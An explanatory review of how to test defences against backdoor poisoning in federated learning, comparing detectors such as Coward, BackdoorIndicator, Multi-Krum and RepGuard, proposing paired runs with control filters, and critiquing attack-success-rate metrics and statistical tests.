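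The server also needs a sensible rule for deciding whom to ban. Rejection by Krum is poor evidence of malice, since Krum discards eight of the nine honest updates in the ten-client example. The trimmed mean doesn't single out clients, so a server using it needs an additional rule to ban anyone.

Bans also make false rejections permanent. Suppose a filter wrongly rejects 10% of honest updates at random. If the server bans clients after one rejection, it will have banned 65% of honest clients by the time each has taken part ten times. Banning after three rejections reduces this to 7%. But filters tend to wrongly reject the same few clients repeatedly, so either rule would probably ban those clients.

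An attacker who takes a new identity also leaves behind the record that stateful defences need. Changing identity before a fifth appearance escapes FedMAST's record of small changes. In their closest test to this situation, Subramanian and colleagues ran FedMAST without that record against the layer-aligned attack, and the detection rate fell from 99.7% to 29.6%. This is only a rough guide to the effect of new identities, because honest clients would still have their records.

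A tester should state how many identities the attacker has, how quickly it can replace them and how the defence treats newcomers. If newcomers start with a good score, an attacker can return under a new identity and escape its earlier record, but if they start with a bad one, the server loses honest clients' first contributions, which may be their only ones in a large phone network.

### When the server changes what it sends out

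Proactive detection uses the link between the server's actions and the clients' updates as part of the defence. The server alters the shared model before sending it out, then observes how each client's training changes the alteration. In *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the alteration is a watermark, itself a harmless backdoor.

The server plants a watermark by briefly training the model on 1,000 images unrelated to the main task, such as handwritten characters when the clients are classifying photographs. It adds its own trigger to some of them and teaches the model to assign the images with the trigger to a fixed class. Honest training usually leaves at least part of the watermark intact, while planting a backdoor with a different target class tends to erase it. When the clients return their models, the server rejects any that assign fewer than 5% of the watermarked images to the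 fixed class.

BackdoorIndicator also plants a pattern, but it looks for clients that preserve the pattern unusually well. Li and colleagues argue that this causes false alarms, because neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to one class with high confidence. On CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, Coward detected 99% of poisoned updates, compared with 93% for BackdoorIndicator, and rejected 9.6% of honest updates, compared with 31%. Coward's main-task accuracy was 90.4%, about one point below BackdoorIndicator's.

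Li and colleagues also suggest that if BackdoorIndicator misses enough poisoned updates for a backdoor to enter the shared model, the pattern it plants in later rounds may help the backdoor survive. A test on stored updates would count the missed updates but would not measure this effect. Existing logs can't be used to score Coward, because the clients in them never received a watermarked model.

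Coward sends the watermark to every selected client along with the model, which gives the attacker something new to study. In the adaptive test, the attacker tried to preserve the watermark by guessing its class and changing the guess at regular intervals. The attack success rate (ASR) is for the shared model.

| Attack | Detection rate | False rejection rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not adaptive | 100% | 5.0% | 10.1% |
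| New guess every five rounds | 99.5% | 4.4% | 10.1% |
| New guess every round | 62.5% | 5.4% | 22.9% |

Without a defence, the ASR was 91.2%, so Coward still prevented most of the damage. Li and colleagues attribute the lower detection rate to correct guesses, and the low ASR to a conflict between the attacker's imitation watermark and its backdoor. But an attacker cycling through nine or ten classes would guess correctly only about a tenth of the time, whether it changed its guess every round or every five rounds, so correct guesses alone don't explain why detection fell by 37.5 points in one case and 0.5 in the other. The backdoor was weaker in the attacker's own model when it changed its guess every round, which may have left more of the watermark intact.

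Li and colleagues mention that the attacker gets feedback on its guesses but don't say what the feedback contains. An attacker told about each rejection could keep a guess that worked, while one without this information would have to try another. Their attacker faced a watermark that always used class 8. Changing the class every round would make any feedback less useful, but it could increase false rejections. In separate runs with each of the nine possible classes, the false rejection rate averaged 9.1% and ranged from 4.0% for class 8 to 17.8% for class 9.

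## How to check that an offline result holds in live training

A detector can catch most poisoned updates and still fail to protect the model. Dao and colleagues tested six detectors against five attacks during live training on CIFAR-10. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and ten clients were drawn at random each round. Each cell gives the detection rate, followed by the attack success rate (ASR) over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

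| Detector | Fixed trigger | DBA | EdgeCase | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | – / 58.2% | – / 37.8% | – / 46.6% | – / 96.9% | – / 100% |
| FLAME | 11.5% / 84.2% | 35.6% / 49.6% | 7.0% / 58.0% | 10.3% / 99.6% | 11.1% / 100% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% / 68.2% | 16.6% / 24.3% | 7.7% / 49.7% | 2.7% / 96.9% | 1.2% / 100% |
| RFLBAT | 36.2% / 39.0% | 37.9% / 16.7% | 37.1% / 46.9% | 36.3% / 93.8% | 35.2% / 100% |
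| FLDetector | 20.0% / 51.9% | 20.0% / 30.4% | 20.0% / 41.9% | 20.0% / 93.5% | 20.0% / 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% / 12.2% | 83.7% / 3.4% | 83.5% / 35.4% | 84.5% / 60.5% | 81.8% / 100% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% / 81.6% | 100% / 2.1% | 99.2% / 24.4% | 93.5% / 17.2% | 99.3% / 100% |

Against IBA, BackdoorIndicator caught 99.3% of the poisoned updates and Multi-Krum caught 81.8%, yet the ASR was 100% with both. Multi-Krum's detection rate stayed between 81.8% and 84.5% for all five attacks, while the ASR ranged from 3.4% to 100%. (The paper's text says that every detector's precision and recall collapsed against A3FL and IBA, but the table shows no such drop for Multi-Krum.)

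Missed updates explain part of this. Multi-Krum accepted about 18% of the poisoned updates, or roughly 55 over 300 rounds.

BackdoorIndicator's detection rate is misleading for another reason. Its precision, the share of rejected updates that were poisoned, was 13.5%. With random selection, about 15% of the updates in rounds with at least one attacker should be poisoned, so a detector that rejected every update in those rounds would have a detection rate of 100% and a precision of about 15%. BackdoorIndicator seems to have rejected nearly every update, much as it did on FEMNIST when no attacker was present. A tester using stored updates could find this problem by reporting the false rejection rate.

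Detection rates also change with the data. DeepSight caught 10.4% of the fixed-trigger attack's poisoned updates on CIFAR-10 and 93.7% on FEMNIST, while Multi-Krum's detection rate fell from 83.0% on CIFAR-10 to 26.3% on FEMNIST. Dao and colleagues don't report the attack success rate for the FEMNIST detector runs, so it is unclear whether DeepSight's better detection stopped the backdoor.

### What the trigger does to a clean model

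The 100% ASR against IBA may also be partly due to the trigger itself, because the optimised trigger reached an ASR of up to 60% before any poisoning. Dao and colleagues compare the trigger to a universal adversarial perturbation, a pattern that makes an ordinary model misclassify most of the images it is added to.

No filter can prevent this, because it doesn't depend on a poisoned update. If the attack success rate was 60% before the attack and 100% afterwards, poisoning added at most 40 points. It may have added less, since the attacker also had 300 rounds to improve the trigger. If BackdoorIndicator rejected nearly every update, the model would hardly have changed, and IBA could have kept optimising the trigger against it.

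The clean-model baseline has a precedent in research on centrally trained models. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) used four models to generate triggers and tested them on a clean classifier and on one trained with 1% of its data poisoned.

| Model used to generate the trigger | ASR on the clean classifier | ASR on the poisoned classifier |
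|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40.9% | 81.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.8% | 84.1% |
| PreResNet18 | 75.5% | 96.5% |
| ResNet18 | 61.4% | 96.8% |

Poisoning added 34 points on average. With the PreResNet18 trigger it added only 21, although the final ASR was 96.5%.

For some triggers, the check makes little difference. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) found that its synthetic-speech trigger barely affected a clean model but worked well on a poisoned one. In federated learning, *FilterFL* (2023) reports an ASR on MNIST of 0.22% without an attack and at least 99.8% under attack with no defence, so almost all of the ASR under attack must come from poisoning.

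A fixed trigger needs only one baseline measurement. With an optimised trigger, the tester should make two:

- Apply the trigger from the attacked run to the clean model. This may understate the trigger's own effect, because the attacker tuned it to a different model.
- Optimise a new trigger against the clean model, with the same amount of computation. This measures what an attacker could achieve without sending a single poisoned update.

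The clean model should have trained for as many rounds as the attacked one. It should also have trained with the same defence, since a defence can change how easily a model is fooled even if nobody attacks it.

### Six runs from one checkpoint

A paired test, in which runs differ only in the condition under study, can separate these effects. The design below combines methods from several published studies and adds a replay and a random filter, which are proposals rather than established practice.

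1. Train a model without attackers and save a checkpoint, together with any records that the defence keeps.
2. Choose the malicious clients and draw the clients for every later round in advance. Fix the random numbers that determine the order of each client's training examples.
3. Start four runs from the checkpoint: with and without the attack, and in each case with and without the defence. When there is no attack, the clients that would have been malicious train honestly.
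4. Log every update in the run with an attack but no defence. Afterwards, replay the log through the same detector with the same settings.
5. Start two more attacked runs with control filters. One filter removes exactly the poisoned updates. The other rejects updates at random, and in each round it rejects as many as the detector did.
6. Repeat everything with new random seeds, the numbers from which a program generates its random choices.

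Suppose the trigger is an optimised one and the runs end with these invented results:

| Run | ASR |
|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 60% |
| Attack, no defence | 100% |
| No attack, detector on | 57% |
| Attack, detector on | 72% |
| Attack, perfect filter | 59% |
| Attack, random filter | 99% |

An ASR of 72% looks like a failure, but the comparisons give a more favourable picture.

| Comparison | Difference | What it isolates |
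|---|---|---|
| Attack and no attack, both without a defence | 40 points | What poisoning adds to the trigger's own effect |
| Attack and no attack, both with the detector | 15 points | What poisoning still adds when the detector is running |
| Detector and perfect filter, both under attack | 13 points | The harm caused by the detector's errors |
| Random filter and detector, both under attack | 27 points | The benefit of the detector's choices, beyond simply rejecting updates |
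| Detector on and off, both without an attack | −3 points | How the detector changes the model when nobody attacks |

The detector reduced poisoning's contribution to the ASR from 40 points to 15. Even a perfect filter would have left the ASR at 59%, so an operator worried about this trigger would also need some way to make the model less sensitive to it. The tester should make the same comparisons for main-task accuracy, because a detector that nearly stops training could also produce a low ASR.

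Earlier papers have used several parts of this design. Most defence papers include a run with an attack but no defence, and *FilterFL* also includes one with neither. Dao and colleagues trained models with each defence and no attacker to measure accuracy and false alarms on FEMNIST, but they don't report the ASR of an optimised trigger on those models.

### What the control filters add

*FedGT* (2023) presents a method for finding malicious clients when the server uses secure aggregation. It reports results for a counterpart to the perfect filter, called the "Oracle", and for a server with no defence. On MNIST with five malicious clients, accuracy was 90.2% with the Oracle, 80.4% without a defence, and 85.0% and 89.6% with two versions of FedGT. With no malicious clients, the Oracle and the undefended server had identical accuracy, as expected of a filter that removes only attackers.

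The same study shows that a detector can lower accuracy when no clients are malicious. In that setting on CIFAR-10, one version of FedGT averaged 80.5% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for the Oracle. Its accuracy also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points compared with 0.2 for the Oracle.

The random filter is a useful comparison because rejecting updates changes training even if the filter can't tell malicious updates from honest ones. In the ten-client example, the malicious update is −1.90 and the honest ones average 0.10. A filter that rejects three updates at random removes the malicious one in 30% of rounds, and the accepted updates then average 0.10. In the other 70%, they average about −0.19. Over many rounds the mean is −0.10, the same as without a filter, but individual rounds vary more.

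If a detector does no better than this, its selection of updates has not helped. If it does worse, it may be removing honest updates that would have diluted the poisoned ones.

Matching only the number of rejections doesn't test whether it matters which honest clients the detector rejects. To test this, the tester could use a filter that rejects malicious and honest clients at the same rates as the detector, but picks at random within each group. If accuracy on unusual clients' data is higher with this filter than with the detector, the detector is probably rejecting the same clients repeatedly.

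### Comparing the replay with the live run

In the first round after the checkpoint, the logged run and the live run have the same model and clients, so the detector should make identical decisions in both. If it doesn't, there is a bug or some uncontrolled randomness. The updates begin to differ only after the detector has rejected an update, so the tester should compare the two detection rates round by round as well as in total.

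Suppose the detector catches 95% of poisoned updates throughout the replay. In the live run, it also catches 95% over the first 20 rounds, but only 70% by round 200. A live test of 20 rounds would miss this decline, and an average over all rounds would hide it.

With a stateful detector, the decline could come from the updates or from the detector's records. The tester can score the logged updates again using the records from the live run. If detection drops to about 70%, the records are probably the cause. If it stays at 95%, the cause is more likely how clients train from the new model.

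An attacker who optimises a trigger or disguises an update in response to the shared model also complicates the comparison, because they will send different updates in the offline and live runs. Testers should begin with an attacker who follows fixed instructions and the same attack schedule in both. They can then repeat the live run with an attacker who adapts to the shared model, and measure how much further the detection rate falls.

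A search of preprints since June 2025 found no study that tests the same detector both on stored updates and in live training under matched conditions. The search was narrow, so such a study may exist. The closest evidence is the contrast between CrowdGuard's own single-round results and those of Ye and colleagues, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of live training.

Dao and colleagues could provide the missing comparison with little extra work. Their undefended runs already produce the updates that a replay requires, and their defended runs already produce the live detection rates.

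### Warm-up and cold start

Switching on a defence can disturb training before any attack begins. Dao and colleagues use a warm-up that lets the model and the defence stabilise before the attack. On CIFAR-10, it lasts 300 rounds or 15% of the original training.

Without a warm-up before the attack, the tester could not tell whether a rise in false rejections came from the attack or from the change of rule. The warm-up also gives stateful defences time to collect records.

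What a paired test measures depends on whether its runs split before or after the warm-up. If they split before it, the attack starts from different models, and the comparison measures the whole effect of adopting the defence. If they split after it, the attack starts from the same model, and the comparison measures only the effect of the defence's decisions during the attack. Both measurements are useful, but a replay should start after the warm-up so that the detector has the same records in both runs.

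Testers should also give the undefended run the same extra training as the defended runs. Dao and colleagues say their attacks on CIFAR-10 begin at round 2,001, which leaves it unclear whether the undefended model also had the additional 300 rounds. If it didn't, the extra training could account for some of the difference between FedAvg and the defences.

A cold start is the better test when the operator can't promise a quiet period. There are at least three such cases:

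- The operator trains a new model and attackers may be present from the first round.
- The server loses its records, or the operator changes the defence's settings so much that the old records are useless.
- An attacker can tell when a defence starts running and strikes at that moment.

Subramanian and colleagues tested the first case with FedMAST, but with only one attacker in each round. Andreina and colleagues tested an intermediate case with BaFFLe, but the backdoor from the early poisoning was gone from the model before the defence started. A harder test would poison the model just before the defence starts, so that BaFFLe's first reference models still contain the backdoor.

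### Measuring the ASR over time

The ASR can change a great deal from round to round, so the result depends on which rounds the tester counts. Dao and colleagues use three measures:

- the mean ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack window
- the peak ASR, which is the highest value in any round
- the backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of rounds after the attack in which the ASR remains above 50%

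Chen and colleagues use the mean and the variability over the last 10% of training rounds. They call the variability a variance, but their formula is for a standard deviation. (As printed, both formulas also count one round too many. In a 100-round run they add up 11 values and divide by ten, so a constant ASR of 50% would come out as 55%. The software may do this correctly.)

Two invented runs show how the measures differ. Each has ten rounds under attack followed by five without an attack, and three rounds represent the longer periods.

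| | Attacked rounds | Honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Steady run | 10, 20, 30, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 30, 20, 10, 5, 5 |
| Erratic run | 10, 60, 95, 50, 20, 10, 5, 5, 90, 25 | 80, 70, 60, 20, 55 |

| Measure | Steady run | Erratic run |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the last three attacked rounds | 40% | 40% |
| Peak | 40% | 95% |
| Lifespan | 0 rounds | 3 rounds |
| Mean over the last three rounds of training | 6.7% | 45% |
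| Standard deviation over the last three rounds of training | 2.4 points | 17.8 points |

The runs look identical when compared by the mean at the end of the attack. The erratic run has a lifespan of three rounds, or four if the tester also counts the last round, when the ASR rose above 50% again. Papers should state which counting rule they use.

If the attack lasts until the end of training, Dao and Chen average over similar periods. If the attack stops earlier, Chen's average measures how much of the backdoor is left, while Dao's measures how well the attack was working when it ended.

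The choice matters in real results too. These are for the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10.

| Aggregation rule | Mean at the end of the attack | Peak | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 rounds |
| Krum | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0 rounds |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 100% | 97 rounds |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 59.4% | 127 rounds |
| Median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 rounds |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 rounds |
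| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 99.6% | 30 rounds |

Robust learning rate is the second-best rule by mean ASR alone, but its ASR reached 100% in at least one round, and the backdoor had a lifespan of 97 rounds. Against EdgeCase, its mean ASR was 2.8% and the backdoor's lifespan was 133 rounds, so the backdoor must have returned around or after the end of the attack. Ozdayi and colleagues describe an experiment in which backdoor accuracy fell from 99% to 2% and then rose to 45% by round 500.

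A peak is a good warning sign but a poor way to compare runs of different lengths, since a longer run has more chances to produce a high value. The length of a test also limits the backdoor lifespan it can measure. Dao and colleagues train for 300 rounds after the attack and report lifespans of 299 rounds for IBA under most rules, so the backdoor probably outlasted the test.

A run can also end too early for its final mean to be informative. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) studies clients that train only the last part of a model and keep the rest fixed. In one setting, the ASR rose from 27.3% to 31.3% over the last ten of 50 rounds and was still rising when training stopped. The mean over those ten rounds gives little indication of what the ASR would be after 200 rounds. The tester should either continue training until the ASR levels off or report that it hadn't levelled off.

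That study also describes accuracy differences of 0.3 and 0.5 points as close to the smallest difference a single run can detect. Averaging over more rounds doesn't solve this, because successive models are nearly the same and share the same clients, data split and starting point. A tester needs separate runs with different seeds to measure how much a result depends on chance.

### Trust-based defences over six seeds

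In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) used six seeds and paired statistical tests to examine defences for federated intrusion detection, in which a model learns to recognise attacks in network traffic. The defences score clients by comparing them with a model that the server trains on its own small, clean dataset.

The study removes several advantages that earlier tests gave defences. The server's data, at least 1,024 samples, do not overlap with any client's data. The study puts the features on a common scale using the training data alone, so no information leaks from the test set. The defence also has no access to the trigger, which is an amount added to some features of a traffic record so that the model classifies the record as benign.

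Tusar and Sazid compared their defence, RepGuard, with FedAvg and FLTrust using ten clients, normally two of them malicious, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3. RepGuard scores each client's model by its internal features, its outputs and its accuracy on the server's data. With two attackers, it keeps the six highest-scoring clients and mixes their updates with the server's. Even with perfect scores, it would therefore reject two of the eight honest clients in every round. Comparing RepGuard with a random filter that keeps six clients would show how much the scoring adds.

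The table gives the average ASR with a trigger of size 1.0 as the clients' data become more alike.

| Defence | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 100% | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| FLTrust | 86% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| RepGuard | 48% | 64% | 58% | 94% |

RepGuard worked best on the most uneven data and had almost no effect when clients had similar data (α = 10), whereas most outlier filters show the opposite pattern. Tusar and Sazid suggest that when useful honest updates are scarce, comparing clients with a trusted model works better than comparing update directions, as FLTrust does. That doesn't explain why RepGuard failed at α = 10, where honest clients should be easiest to recognise.

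At α = 0.1, the 38-point difference between RepGuard and FLTrust had a p-value of 0.008 in a paired t-test. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two defences were equally good. Pairing the runs by seed lowered the p-value, since an unpaired test on the same averages and standard deviations gives about 0.03.

The Wilcoxon test, which uses only the signs and ranks of the six differences, gave a p-value of 0.06. Its exact version gives 0.0625 when one defence wins on five seeds and loses on the sixth by the smallest margin of the six, so that is probably what happened. With six seeds, the test cannot give a p-value below 0.031. The study also varied the number of attackers, making eight comparisons with FLTrust, and a simple correction for this would raise the t-test's p-value from 0.008 to 0.064. RepGuard is probably better at α = 0.1, but the size of its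 advantage is uncertain, since the t-test result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 61 points.

Tusar and Sazid began with three seeds, which put RepGuard's ASR at α = 0.1 at 36%, compared with 48% when they used more. On another dataset, NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, one version of RepGuard appeared to have a large and significant advantage over FLTrust with three seeds. With six seeds, the ASRs were 40.0% and 58.6%, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.20). Detecting smaller differences takes many more runs. If the paired differences varied as much as they seem to have at α = 0.1, a tester would need about 40 seeds for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap.

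Trigger size mattered more than the choice of defence. With a trigger of size 0.5, the attack success rate (ASR) was 10% for RepGuard, 23% for FLTrust and 40% for FedAvg. At size 2 and above, it was close to 100% for all three. In a harsher experiment with a trigger of size 5, the ASR was between 93% and 97% whichever defence the server used, although RepGuard and FLTrust made the model much better at its main task.

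The abstract says that no defence works against strong triggers, but this holds for only two of the three datasets. On NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, with a trigger of size 5, the trust-based defences reduced the attack success rate from 99.9% to between 40% and 59%.

The results on the third dataset, NF-ToN-IoT, show why the runs without an attack matter. The ASR was 33% under FedAvg and about 100% with every defence. Tusar and Sazid attribute the low figure to FedAvg's weak classifier, not to robustness. Their tables don't give the trigger's ASR on a model that was never poisoned. A large trigger can push a traffic record far outside its normal range, and a clean model might also classify such a record as benign. Some of the defences' failures at large trigger sizes could therefore be due to the trigger itself rather than to poisoned updates they missed.

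Tusar and Sazid also tested an adaptive attacker who knows that RepGuard compares internal features and trains a model to keep those features normal on clean data. The attack success rate (ASR) was 38.7%, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary attack, and it hardly changed when they gave this goal up to 40 times as much weight in training. They conclude that keeping the features normal conflicts with planting the backdoor. They acknowledge that their attacker is weaker than recent ones that adapt the trigger.

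Giving the defence knowledge of the trigger made a much larger difference. When RepGuard could apply the attacker's exact trigger to the server's data and penalise clients whose models responded to it, the ASR fell from 49% to 12% (p = 0.016). Tusar and Sazid argue that some earlier defences achieved low ASRs because they had this kind of knowledge, which a real server would not have.

These live runs lasted only five rounds in the harsher setting and three in the milder one, so a rejection in the first round could affect at most four later rounds. That is too few to see a detector's records drift, a backdoor fade or an attacker learn from rejections. Runs of several hundred rounds would give those effects time to appear, and the six seeds and paired tests would be just as useful there.
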